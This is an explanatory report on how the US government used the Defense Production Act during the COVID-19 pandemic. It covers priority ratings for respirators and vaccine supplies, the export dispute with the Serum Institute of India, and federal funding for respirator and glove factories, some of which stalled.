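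Agencies gave many of the hoarded goods to hospitals and emergency workers. The White House's August report lists 192,000 N95 respirators, 130,000 surgical masks and 299,000 pairs of gloves among them. These were useful to the recipients but small compared with national demand. In April, 3M's American plants were making 192,000 respirators about every four hours. Prosecutions may have discouraged other hoarders, but nobody has measured by how much.

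### Respirator orders and the shortages that remained

The government bought most of the respirators it secured under the act. Between March and September 2020, HHS and FEMA put priority ratings on 12 contracts and task orders for about 889 million N95 and similar respirators. GAO puts their initial value at $623.5 million, or about 70 cents per respirator.

| Supplier | Buyer | Contracts and task orders | Dates in 2020 | Initial value |
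|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | HHS | 1 | March 26 | $172.9 million |
| 3M | FEMA | 6 | April 15 to August 29 | $104.3 million |
| Honeywell | HHS | 2 | March 28 and April 20 | $172.9 million |
| O&M Halyard | HHS | 1 | March 30 | $62.3 million |
| Moldex-Metric | HHS | 1 | April 6 | $49.9 million |
| Draeger | HHS | 1 | April 7 | $31.2 million |

The individual amounts add up to $30 million less than GAO's total, and GAO does not explain the difference.

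A FEMA official told GAO that suppliers had delivered 166.5 million of the respirators FEMA ordered by September 10. HHS gave GAO no delivery figures for its own contracts, so confirmed deliveries came to less than a fifth of what the two agencies had ordered. FEMA was probably buying the imports that 3M had promised in the April 6 agreement, since all of FEMA's rated orders went to 3M and the number delivered matches the agreement exactly.

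State, local, tribal and territorial governments were still asking FEMA for large quantities of protective equipment.

| Item | Open requests on August 4, 2020 | Open requests on September 4, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | over 6 million | over 2.7 million |
| Surgical masks | over 28 million | over 15.8 million |
| Nitrile gloves | over 139 million | over 149.3 million |
| Gowns | over 11 million | 8.8 million |

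These figures leave out hospitals and other buyers looking for supplies on their own. FEMA did not expect the supply of medical N95 respirators to catch up with demand until January 2021, even though domestic production was growing.

Requests for masks and gowns fell over the month, but FEMA was also buying and distributing equipment, so the drop is weak evidence of the export rule's effect. Requests for nitrile gloves rose while the rule was in force. The United States imported almost all of its nitrile gloves, as GAO later noted, so there was little domestic production for an export limit to keep in the country.

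## Priority orders for vaccine inputs, and ratings that collide

By autumn 2020, federal agencies had stopped rating contracts for masks and ventilators and were instead rating contracts for vaccines, treatments and tests. They placed 73 priority ratings through September 2021, which GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021) breaks down by date.

| Ratings for | Mar–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 | Jul–Sep 2021 | Total |
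|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, ventilators and similar supplies | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Vaccines and therapeutics | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Diagnostics | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 73 |

The vaccine supplies included syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment. Six of the 17 ratings for vaccines and therapeutics went to vaccine manufacturing contracts, and others went to antibody treatments.

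In January 2021, President Biden promised to use the act for "a full-scale, wartime effort" against supply shortages. Agencies placed only 15 ratings in the first nine months of that year, compared with 58 in 2020. But the count understates the ratings' reach, because each vaccine maker's rating flowed down to all of its suppliers.

### What a vaccine maker has to buy

A COVID-19 vaccine usually passes through two factories. The first makes the drug substance, the active part of the vaccine. The second puts it into vials, a step the industry calls fill and finish.

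For vaccines grown in living cells, such as AstraZeneca's, the first factory needs bioreactors (large tanks for growing the cells), sterile disposable bags to line them, cell culture media to feed the cells, single-use tubing to move liquids, and filters to purify the product. Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines need lipids, fatty molecules that form a shell around the fragile mRNA. The second factory needs glass vials, and the clinics need syringes and needles.

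Few companies make the more specialized items, and a vaccine maker cannot easily swap a customized bag for another company's. According to Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, an executive at ABEC, which makes bioreactors and their bags, said in May 2021 that the company's lead time for bags was 16 to 18 weeks and that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months. AstraZeneca concentrated demand further by planning for about 20 plants around the world to make its vaccine with the same equipment and materials. This helped keep the product consistent but made all the plants depend on the same suppliers.

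### Pfizer's late rating

The Defense Department and HHS ran Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop and manufacture vaccines. It signed large contracts with six vaccine makers in 2020, and by the end of the year all six had a DO rating, the lower of the two levels. A Navy captain who led the program's manufacturing work compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges, according to DVIDS, a Defense Department news service.

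Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson got their ratings in September 2020, and AstraZeneca got its in October. Pfizer had refused one, and its July agreement to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion did not allow a federal official to watch production inside its plants. Pfizer made the vaccine in its own American factories, so it did not need the government's help to find production space. But it still had to buy materials from outside suppliers, which now had to serve its rated competitors first.

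In December, Pfizer's chief executive publicly asked for help under the act. The company's second contract, signed on December 22, came with a rating that covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended the rating to filling pumps and filtration units. Officials probably had to do this separately because a rating does not automatically cover production equipment.

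Bown suggests that Pfizer may have run short of inputs because other vaccine makers had priority. If so, the earlier ratings helped create Pfizer's need for a rating of its own.

Vaccine makers told GAO that the ratings helped them keep a steady flow of supplies. In February 2021, the United States became the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available. The ratings don't fully explain that early supply, since the government had also committed billions of dollars to factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

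### When every buyer has a rating

Suppose a factory makes 120 filters a week, and four customers each want 60. Customers A, B and C make COVID-19 vaccines, and the fourth makes a cancer drug. For simplicity, suppose the factory divides its filters evenly among customers with the same priority.

| Who has a rating | A gets | B gets | C gets | Cancer drug maker gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
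| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| A and B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| All four | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

If only A has a rating, its supply doubles. If B and C have ratings too, A gets only 10 more filters a week than it would if nobody had one, and if all four customers have ratings, A gains nothing. The factory makes 120 filters a week in every case.

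Rating all three vaccine makers' orders still helps the vaccine program, which gets 120 filters a week instead of 90. The extra 30 would otherwise have gone to the cancer drug. But the ratings don't direct filters to the most promising of the three vaccines.

Latecomers do worse under HHS's actual rules than under an even split. If A and B had ordered first, the factory would have to reject C's order, and C would get no filters despite its rating. This gives companies a reason to order early and too much. The rules forbid using a rating to get more than a contract requires, or sooner than necessary, but a filter supplier can't easily check whether buyers comply. Bollyky and Bown (2021), in *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem*, add that secrecy about the ratings encouraged other companies to hoard supplies before the next priority order arrived.

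A company that cannot get what it needs can ask HHS to settle the matter with a directive. But the company that receives the directive cannot pass it on to its own suppliers without permission, so it may lack the parts to comply.

#### The meltblown fabric case

Ratings collided in the first months of the pandemic. N95 respirators and ventilators both need meltblown fabric, a filter made of very fine plastic fibers. An HHS official told GAO that more than 10 companies with ratings were trying to get the fabric at the same time. HHS officials helped the companies find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric.

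One company told GAO that rated orders got it meltblown fabric in time to meet its delivery date. This is consistent with the official's account, because a rating can help whoever is first in line. The companies GAO interviewed had federal contracts, so the interviews are weak evidence about the companies that had to wait.

In the spring of 2020, HHS, FEMA, the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies began meeting to discuss how ratings might affect supply chains. HHS also wrote a template for staff to assess how a proposed rating would affect other contracts and suppliers.

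#### Rationing among vaccine makers

Officials ended up rationing some vaccine materials themselves. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier of filters and other equipment, said in January 2021 that his company was talking almost daily with "colonels and majors" and with the vaccine makers. He said they had to make trade-offs because supply was limited.

The officers did not know which vaccines the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was independent of their program, would authorize. By the end of 2021 it had not authorized the vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi, all of which had priority ratings. Contamination or expiry at a plant run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions also ruined about 195 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and 105 million of AstraZeneca's. Some scarce materials therefore went into vaccines that Americans never received. Backing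 several candidates was still sensible in 2020, because most vaccine trials fail.

Bown also argues that the ratings may have discouraged suppliers from expanding. Suppliers could not charge more for rated orders than for unrated ones, so a supplier that expected the ratings to last had less reason to build new production lines if the price was too low. He does not measure this effect. Suppliers could still raise prices for all customers, and some expanded anyway. Pall, a filter maker that supplied AstraZeneca's plants, announced a $114 million investment in January 2021. Apart from the ratings, suppliers had reason to be cautious because demand for their products would probably fall once the pandemic ended.

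### Medicines and materials that had to wait

The clearest case of a displaced medicine is Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Its owner, Horizon Therapeutics, had hired Catalent to fill its vials. Catalent was also filling vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson at its Indiana site, and the priority ratings on those orders forced it to put the vaccines first. Horizon announced a supply disruption in December 2020.

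Vaccines displaced other products in Germany too, where the act did not apply. IDT Biologika, another contract manufacturer, filled vials for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca by postponing other work, including doses of Takeda's experimental dengue vaccine. Bollyky and Bown take this as a sign that Tepezza might have lost its place even without a rating. That seems reasonable, but Takeda agreed to give up the capacity it had booked. Horizon had no such choice, and the act protected Catalent from a claim for damages.

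Nobody outside the supply chain knows how many other contracts suppliers broke to fill rated orders. One COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer warned GAO that ratings could constrain supplies for other lifesaving medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. GAO does not report that a flu vaccine shortage followed.

Some of the competing uses were outside medicine. Hospitals needed liquid oxygen for patients, but cities use it to treat water and launch sites use it for rockets, so agencies discussed how ratings on hospital contracts would affect the other users. Manufacturers use resin in both syringes and firehoses, and hurricanes and ice storms had severely limited production in Texas and Louisiana, where most American resin comes from. Federal agencies met several times to make sure that both hospitals and fire departments could get resin products.

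HHS could not have settled these conflicts well by considering only health care, and different departments oversee the other users of oxygen and resin.

### The dispute with the Serum Institute of India

The Serum Institute of India makes more vaccine doses than any other company. In early 2021 it was producing AstraZeneca's vaccine, under the name Covishield, and preparing to produce Novavax's. American plants had ratings for both vaccines, so Serum was competing with rated buyers for many of the same supplies.

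Serum's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, raised the problem at a World Bank panel on March 4. He said that manufacturers needed "a lot of bags, filters and critical items" from the United States, particularly for the Novavax vaccine, Reuters reported. Within days the company wrote to the Indian government asking it to intervene, and blamed the DPA for difficulties in importing cell culture media, tubing assemblies and other materials, according to PTI's *Serum Institute seeks govt’s intervention over import of COVID vaccine raw material* (2021).

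On April 16, as infections surged in India, Poonawalla publicly asked Biden to "lift the embargo" on raw material exports. The chief executives of Biological E., another Indian vaccine maker, and Germany's CureVac made similar complaints. In May, French President Emmanuel Macron called on the United States to stop banning exports of vaccines and their ingredients.

#### The American reply

The administration denied imposing any "outright bans" on exports of vaccines or their inputs, according to The Hindu's *Biden administration denies ‘outright ban’ on vaccine raw materials*. But when asked about the supposed export controls on April 22, a State Department spokesperson defended them as part of a successful effort to vaccinate Americans.

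Officials explained the policy more fully on April 26, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on COVID-19 in India* (2021). They said ratings required suppliers to fill US government contracts first but did not restrict sales to anyone else, and that all the suppliers they worked with were exporting. They blamed the shortage on demand, saying the world normally made about 4 billion vaccine doses a year and was now trying to make roughly 14 billion more.

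The same officials announced that the United States would give Serum some materials that the US government had ordered for its own AstraZeneca production. One official told a reporter that the shipment consisted of 36 Millipore filters. The officials said the government had not made the manufacturer fill Serum's order, because "we don't have that power".

A statement the day before had said only that the United States had "identified sources" of the raw material India urgently needed. The Diplomat's *US Aids India's Vaccine Efforts Cleverly* (2021) criticized this wording as lawyerly and convoluted, but the wording was accurate, because the government was giving away its own supplies and leaving the ratings in place.

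Both sides of the dispute can cite the filters as evidence. Bollyky and Bown argue that Serum may have benefited from the DPA, because a rating had presumably helped the United States get the filters. But the United States could spare them only because they were for a vaccine it was not using. AstraZeneca had not applied for American authorization, and by April 1 the government had bought 1.2 billion doses from various companies, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Without the rating, Serum might have been able to buy the filters itself, and sooner.

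#### The ratings removed in June

On June 3, the White House (2021) announced that it was removing the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. The three companies would continue making their vaccines, but their American suppliers could now decide which orders to fill first. The White House explained that the country had enough of the vaccines it had already authorized. Bown thinks the foreign complaints also contributed to the decision.

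The change gave Serum the same priority as the American plants making the same two vaccines. Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson kept their ratings, so Serum would still have had to wait behind them for any material they also needed. According to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*, the effect might be small.

### Did the ratings limit exports?

Poonawalla's claim of an embargo was wrong. Bown calls the accusation of an export ban "factually incorrect", and trade data show that American companies continued to ship vaccine supplies to Serum and other Indian manufacturers. Unlike FEMA's mask rule, the ratings did not require exporters to get approval.

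A rating can still reduce exports without banning them. If the fourth customer in the filter example is an Indian vaccine maker, it gets 30 filters a week when nobody has a rating and none when A, B and C all have one. The supplier is free to export in both cases, but in the second it has no filters left to export. Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues (2021) note in *The Covid-19 Vaccine Production Club* that governments can also limit exports of finished vaccines through delays and other less visible measures that are often as effective as a ban.

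The ratings' effect on exports is unknown. Bollyky and Bown find little evidence of the damage that critics alleged, and point out that bag makers could not have met demand in any case. Exports continued, but suppliers might have exported more without the ratings. Measuring the effect would require knowing whose orders the suppliers delayed, and neither administration disclosed the exact terms of its priority contracts. Bollyky and Bown blame this secrecy for much of the anger abroad.

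They also doubt that scarce bioreactor bags should have gone to Serum's Novavax production, since no regulator had yet authorized that vaccine. The same objection applies to the American plants making the vaccine, which had a priority rating until June.

Bown (2023) argues that the American approach created problems for international cooperation, including how to ration inputs and how to define an export restriction. When officials rationed materials in 2020, they knew a lot about what American plants needed but very little about what plants in Europe or India needed. He thinks this almost certainly made their choices worse for the world as a whole. The United States began coordinating supplies with the European Commission in March 2021 and with India in April.

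The limits on finished vaccines were closer to an export ban. Under the 2020 contracts, each company had to supply its first US-made doses, hundreds of millions in all, to the US government before it could export any. Moderna's chief executive complained in April 2021 that export embargoes were stopping American companies from supplying other countries, according to the Associated Press article *Indian vaccine maker asks US to ease export curbs*.

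These limits may have reduced US vaccine production. By the end of 2021, American plants had made about 1 billion doses, compared with more than 2.5 billion in Europe and 1.6 billion in India. Pfizer and Moderna added much more capacity in Europe than in the United States, and Bown argues that uncertainty about when American plants could export was one reason. He does not estimate how much this mattered, and European funding for BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, would also have favored production in Europe.

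### Merck and Johnson & Johnson

In March 2021 the government used the act to bring together two competitors, Johnson & Johnson and Merck. Johnson & Johnson had an authorized vaccine but too little manufacturing capacity. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, had dropped its own candidate after a disappointing early trial. Under a deal dated March 2, the government paid Merck $269 million to convert plants for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The level of the deal's priority rating is not public.

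The need for new capacity became more urgent that month, when Emergent's plant had to shut down for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. A factory in the Netherlands was then the only one making the drug substance that American plants needed to fill vials.

Merck could not replace the lost production quickly. Its Pennsylvania plant took seven months to start filling vials, and its North Carolina plant, which was supposed to make the scarcer drug substance, produced nothing in 2021. GM had needed about a month to ship its first ventilators. A priority rating could help Merck get equipment sooner, but Merck still had to refit its plants for another company's vaccine.

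The government probably could not have forced the companies that already had working vaccines to expand faster. As Bown reads HHS's rules, a company has to accept rated orders only up to the amount it sold in the past two years, and the COVID-19 vaccines were new. Pfizer and Moderna instead expanded under ordinary purchase contracts. They had supplied the United States with more than 360 million doses by the end of June, months before Merck filled its first vials for Johnson & Johnson.

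## Paying for new production capacity

Priority ratings and export limits mostly redistributed what factories were already making, so the government also paid companies to expand production. By September 2021 it had put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to produce medical supplies in the United States, according to GAO. Respirator makers expanded within about a year, but only two of the six glove makers that the government had funded were making gloves by April 2024.

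### The risk of building for an emergency

A new production line can take years to pay for itself, but the demand that justifies it may last only months. Title III of the DPA gives the government several ways to take on part of that risk:

- A grant pays some of the cost of buildings or equipment. Grants have been the main form of Title III aid, usually with the aim that the government and the company each pay half, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Production Act*.
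- A purchase commitment is a promise to buy some of the output.
- A loan, or a guarantee of a private lender's loan, helps the company raise the money, but the company has to pay it back.

Suppose a company could install a respirator line for $12 million. The line makes 40 million respirators a year, and during the shortage each one sells for 20 cents more than it costs to make. Once cheap imports return, the line earns nothing and the company shuts it down.

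| Government help | Company's result if the shortage lasts one year | If it lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million loss | $4 million profit |
| $6 million grant | $2 million profit | $10 million profit |
| Commitment to buy the second year's output at the shortage price | $4 million profit | $4 million profit |
| $12 million loan, ignoring interest | $4 million loss | $4 million profit |

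The grant and the purchase commitment remove the company's risk of a loss. The loan doesn't, so it helps only a company that already wants to build and can't borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms. The purchase commitment may cost the government nothing if the shortage continues, because the company can sell to other customers. If the shortage ends early, the government has to buy 40 million respirators it may not need.

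None of these tools keeps the production line running in the third year, because someone would have to keep paying more for its respirators than for imported ones.

### Where the money went

Only six of the 60 projects, worth about $200 million, used the DPA. The other 54 had the same purpose but relied on other legal authority, and HHS supplied most of the money. The government could therefore have run most of this program without the DPA, but it still needed Congress's appropriations.

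| Type of supply | Projects | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Testing materials | 30 | $1,773.4 million |
| Protective equipment | 18 | $957.5 million |
| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes and vials | 3 | $230 million |
| Pharmaceuticals and other | 4 | $90.4 million |
| Materials for protective equipment and ventilators | 5 | $25.6 million |

Nineteen projects were complete by the end of September 2021, meaning that the companies had begun producing at the higher rates they had agreed to. Another 29 were due within the following year and the last 12 by September 2024.

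#### Money for defense suppliers

The CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, gave the Defense Department $1 billion for DPA purchases to prevent, prepare for and respond to COVID-19. The department planned to spend $687 million of it on defense suppliers in financial distress, mainly in aviation, space, shipbuilding and microelectronics. It set aside about $213 million for medical supplies and $100 million for a loan program, as GAO found in 2020.

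The department could argue that the pandemic had caused the distress, and that a specialized supplier is hard to replace once it has closed. One award kept a shipbuilding company's capacity in place when the pandemic hurt the local economy. But this spending preserved existing military production and did not increase the supply of masks or tests. GAO later put the total for this spending at $730 million, more than three times what the department spent on health resources under Title III.

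In a Cato Institute critique, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that the act has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries. The aid to defense suppliers fits that description better than the medical projects do. But that aid probably did not delay the medical projects in 2020. By the end of that September, the two departments had awarded only about $637 million of the $1.5 billion they planned to spend on medical production, so they were not short of money.

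### How respirator production grew sixfold

American factories raised N95 respirator production from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. Four federally funded projects added more than 50 million a month, a little over a fifth of the increase. GAO attributes the rest to manufacturers' own investments.

The federal contribution may have been larger than a fifth. In 2020 the government also spent $18.2 million on three projects to make filter material. Mask makers had been competing for one such material, meltblown fabric. At full capacity, the projects could supply enough material for about 160 million N95s a month, if none of it went into ordinary masks. Some of the respirator production that manufacturers added with their own money may have depended on this material. Federal orders for nearly 900 million respirators also gave manufacturers a reason to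 invest.

However, some of the companies that received federal funding might have expanded without it, so the increase in output doesn't show how much of the growth the funding caused.

Respirator makers were well placed to expand quickly. Before 2020 they already met most American demand, mainly from industries such as construction and mining, so they could add machines to working factories. 3M received two awards in April and May 2020, with a combined federal share of $202 million, to add 39 million respirators a month. That would more than double the 35 million a month it was making in the United States that spring.

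GAO's 2020 list includes five awards for N95 production, worth $278.7 million in total, to fund a planned capacity of 822 million respirators a year. The government was paying about 34 cents for each respirator of annual capacity, roughly half what it paid to buy one respirator. This was a good price if the factories stayed in use. By May 2021, domestic manufacturers could make more respirators than the estimated American demand.

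#### What the companies said

GAO interviewed representatives of six companies that had received money to expand. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have on their own, and three said they would not have made the investment without it. All six had minor trouble with the contracting process, such as negotiating terms or submitting invoices.

These answers are encouraging but weak evidence. GAO calls the sample "nongeneralizable", and if one company had changed its answer, either result would have moved by 17 percentage points. The companies had reason to speak well of a program that was paying them, and there was no comparison group of companies that expanded without federal money. GAO reported the interviews in March 2021, before agencies signed the ten glove and rubber deals that year.

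### The glove factories

The United States had almost no nitrile glove industry to expand. Between May and September 2021, federal agencies funded ten projects for gloves and their raw materials, including new factories. GAO reported that the projects would add about 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024.

HHS later gave a much lower target of 7.2 billion gloves a year, or 600 million a month, from an investment of about $574 million, though the two targets may cover different projects. By November 2023, HHS expected capacity of only about 2.4 billion a year by September 2024, according to WAER's *More medical gloves are coming from China* (2023). That would meet about 2 percent of US demand, which is more than 100 billion exam gloves a year.

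Three of the projects had received about $290 million between them:

| Company and location | Product | Federal funding | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Star NBR, Virginia | Nitrile rubber | $123 million | Plant built but idle in late 2023 |
| United Safety Technology, Maryland | Gloves | $96.1 million | Factory unfinished; HHS had terminated the contract by April 2024 |
| Renco, New Hampshire | Gloves | $70 million | New production lines only partly assembled in late 2023 |

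Inflation and unexpected construction costs hurt these companies, but cheap imports were a bigger problem. Chinese manufacturers were selling gloves for about 2 cents each. United Safety Technology's chief executive, Dan Izhaky, told The Baltimore Banner that private financing disappeared once it was clear that Chinese gloves would undercut American ones. He had founded the company in 2020. Of the six glove makers that received funding, only Showa was an established manufacturer.

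#### A rubber plant without customers

Blue Star had planned a rubber plant and a glove factory next to each other, with some shared costs, but it got federal money only for the rubber plant. Becker's Hospital Review's *$123M nitrile glove plant in stasis after temporary shortage* reports that the plant was ready in spring 2023 but still needed $60 million to connect utilities. The glove factory would cost another $170 million.

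Private investors would not pay for the project until there was enough demand for the rubber, and that demand depended on the glove factory running, according to Cardinal News' *CEO remains optimistic about stalled Wythe County glove factory project* (2023).

Blue Star's plant could make 90,000 metric tons of rubber a year, enough for 12 billion ordinary gloves, and needed to sell at least 40,000 tons to break even. HHS expected the glove makers it had funded to have capacity for 2.3 billion gloves a year by March 2024. Even if they all ran at full capacity and bought only from Blue Star, they would use about 17,000 tons of rubber a year.

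Scott Maier, Blue Star's chief executive, says that when he asked the government for more help, officials told him his contract required him only to create the capacity to make rubber, not to make any. When NPR asked about this for a story that WAER carried, HHS did not directly confirm or deny it. If Maier is right, the government paid for a factory without arranging for anyone to buy its product.

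An idle factory can still be worth having if it can start quickly in the next emergency, but these factories were unfinished and could not. Blue Star had even moved hundreds of motors from its reactors into storage.

### Syringes and the loan program

The largest award on GAO's 2020 list of expansion projects went to ApiJect, which was developing a prefilled plastic injector. In May 2020 the government gave the company $138 million to build capacity for 540 million injectors a year by the end of 2020. In August 2021 ApiJect was still waiting for the FDA to approve the injectors, according to GAO's *U.S. International Development Finance Corporation* (2021). The injectors could not have been used in the first months of the American vaccination campaign, which relied on ordinary syringes.

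ApiJect also sought a federal loan for a larger, $590 million project in North Carolina through a program that the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) ran with the Defense Department. The DFC normally finances projects in developing countries, and Defense officials said their department had not used the DPA's lending power since the 1950s.

By June 2021 the DFC had received 178 applications for about $27 billion in loans. It had completed none by mid-October. Its estimate of how long a loan would take had grown from three or four months to between nine and 15 months, partly because several agencies had to review each application. ApiJect signed a finance agreement in May 2021, but five months later it had not met the conditions for receiving any money, which included securing property rights to the site.

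The DFC's most public failure involved Eastman Kodak, the photography company. In July 2020 the agency announced a letter of interest for a $765 million loan to help Kodak make drug ingredients. The letter did not commit the government to lend, but investors reacted as if Kodak were about to get the money, and its share price soared. Critics raised questions about stock trading and executives' stock options around the announcement. The DFC put the loan on hold in August and never made it.

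GAO records only one Title III loan for fiscal years 2018 to 2024. In 2023, the government lent an American company $410 million to expand its capacity to make vaccines and critical medicines, but the loan came too late for the emergency that had prompted the program.

### When demand fell

Mask and gown makers also struggled after the emergency. Iowa Public Radio (2023) reported that executives wrote to Congress in late 2023, warning that the effort to build up American production of gloves, masks and gowns was in danger of collapsing and that some companies faced imminent financial ruin. The companies were laying off workers instead of increasing production. Established N95 manufacturers could probably cope better than new mask companies because they could go back to supplying construction and mining.

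Hospitals had little reason to pay extra for American goods. Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NPR that buyers will choose a one-cent glove over a five-cent one. The hospital would pay the higher price now, but the whole country would benefit from having a domestic factory in the next pandemic.

Manufacturers asked for long-term purchase contracts, or for the government to reimburse hospitals that bought American products. Greg LeRoy, who runs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, suggested strictly enforcing requirements that federal agencies buy American-made gloves. This would be cheaper than trying to compete with China for the whole market, but it would support only a small industry.

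Congress appropriated another $10 billion for medical supplies under the DPA in March 2021. That September, a federal strategy called for sustained investment over ten years. By 2023, the HHS official in charge of the program told Congress that the pandemic money was running out and that the industry needed an annual budget. In 2024, J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, was still asking HHS how many of its seven glove and rubber contracts were complete and whether the companies were producing anything (Vance (2024), in *Vance Letter to HHS on PPE Shortages*).

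Some American glove production has survived. U.S. Medical Glove Company promotes domestically sourced nitrile gloves approved for airport security officers in its press release *U.S.-Made Gloves Receiving Widespread Acclaim* (2026). In October 2025, the company was buying a closed mill in Ohio, with plans that could create up to 550 jobs, according to the Statehouse News Bureau's *Nitrile glove manufacturer to take over historic mill in Chillicothe* (2025).

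American manufacturers now support a Trump administration tariff plan that they say would close a "back door" for Chinese protective equipment (Borneman, 2026, *Trump Tariff Plan Would Close The Back Door For Chinese PPE*). Tariffs could make American factories more competitive without another round of grants, but hospitals would probably bear much of the cost.

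## How long the government took to decide

HHS and GM reached a ventilator contract 12 days after Trump's memorandum of March 27, 2020, and GM delivered the last of the ventilators 145 days later. The government was much slower to use some of its other powers.

| Power | President acted | First result | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation order for protective equipment | April 3 | April 7, order took effect | 4 |
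| Priority rating for respirators | March 18 | March 26, contract with 3M | 8 |
| Priority rating for GM's ventilators | March 27 | April 8, contract | 12 |
| Capacity funding | March 27 | April 15, first two awards | 19 |
| Voluntary agreement | March 27 | August 17, agreement established | 143 |

Some of these figures are probably too low, because a contract's date may be earlier than its rating. HHS added the rating to one respirator order after placing it, according to GAO's 2025 review. Capacity funding was also slower than the first awards suggest, since nine of the 18 awards on GAO's 2020 list came in July and August.

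The count also starts only when the president acted, so it leaves out any earlier weeks in which HHS could have used the rating power it had held since 2012 but didn't. The head of the government's Supply Chain Advisory Group told GAO that the pandemic had caught the government off guard, and that the government had been trying to catch up ever since.

### The approval chain

An agency that wanted to use the act for medical supplies had to get its request through three bodies, all of them created between January and April 2020:

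1. The Joint DPA Office, which FEMA and HHS led together, reviewed the request.
2. The Unified Coordination Group, which FEMA and HHS also led and which ran the pandemic response, reviewed it again.
3. The White House Coronavirus Task Force made the final decision.

FEMA and HHS also placed all 25 of the early ratings for medical supplies, so in the first two steps they were largely reviewing their own requests. A FEMA official told GAO that the task force considered other factors: the manufacturer's existing business with health care providers, whether it could supply all its customers, and how much individual states were buying from it.

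In urgent cases, an agency could go ahead if the task force did not object within an hour. GAO does not report how often agencies used this shortcut or how long ordinary requests took.

Trump approved the ventilator orders directly by presidential memorandum, so they did not go through the chain of review. GM's contract still took 12 days, most of them spent settling how many ventilators the government wanted and at what price. HHS signed rated contracts with seven other ventilator makers between April 7 and April 14, five to 12 days after Trump's second ventilator memorandum. A faster review would therefore have saved little time on these orders.

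Some of the delay was deliberate. Officials said the task force favored a "tailored approach" that would equip hospitals while disrupting private industry as little as possible. That policy would have held back requests even if the three bodies had worked faster.

### Few people who knew the law

The federal government as a whole had plenty of practice with priority ratings, but almost all of it was in military buying. The Defense Department rates all its procurement contracts. GAO collected these estimates for fiscal years 2018 to 2024:

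| Department | Priority ratings |
|---|---|
| Defense | 2.1 million |
| Energy | 412,204 |
| Homeland Security | 1,536 |
| Health and Human Services | 82 |
| Commerce | 13 |

Only three of HHS's 20 contracting officers had ever used the act's rating powers, and the department had offered no formal training in them before the pandemic. FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees. During the emergency, it received 26 more people from FEMA, HHS and the Defense Department, but only some of them knew the act and many needed training, as GAO reported in 2021.

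Companies that wanted to help had trouble finding the right official. The White House, several task forces and FEMA's regional offices all contacted industry separately. FEMA acknowledged in its *COVID-19 Initial Assessment Report* (2021) that no single person had a complete picture. Its business operations center grew from 4 to 48 people and had to screen more than 8,000 offers and inquiries. Many companies complained that nobody followed up.

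Money also moved slowly between departments. HHS held most of the funds for new medical production, while the Defense Department had the contracting staff. To spend HHS's money, the Defense Department generally needed an order under the Economy Act, the law that lets one agency buy through another. The two departments agreed on a procedure on April 23, but in June the Pentagon's acquisition chief was still telling Congress that transfers were hard to complete on time. GAO does not say how many days of delay this caused.

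Capacity funding would have taken much longer without the emergency waiver. Defense officials told GAO that the presidential determination normally required for such funding takes six to 12 months.

#### Not knowing how much to buy

Officials also had little idea how many ventilators the country needed. States asked for 133,239 in the second half of March. FEMA began tracking each state's supply and projected needs on March 31, four days after Trump's memorandum on GM. The next day it started requiring states to support their requests with figures on their existing ventilators and occupied hospital beds.

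The emergency that states had prepared for did not happen. On May 12, hospitals were using 29,192 of the 106,069 ventilators in FEMA's national data, or about 28 percent. Doctors had learned by then that many patients did better with other breathing support, which no survey in March could have shown. But a count of existing ventilators would have given HHS a firmer basis for its talks with Ventec and GM.

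### What was ready, and what wasn't

HHS already had a procedure for rated orders. In 2008, GAO found that some departments had no rules for using their Title I powers, and each of them wrote some afterward. HHS's rules had been in force since 2015, which helps explain how a department with so little experience could sign a dozen rated contracts in less than three weeks.

HHS had not followed GAO's other advice from 2008, to consider rating contracts before an emergency. It told GAO that it had seen no need because it could get its supplies on the commercial market. That was true until the market failed, which was the situation GAO had wanted departments to prepare for. HHS later considered adding a clause to its contracts to warn suppliers that the contracts could be rated.

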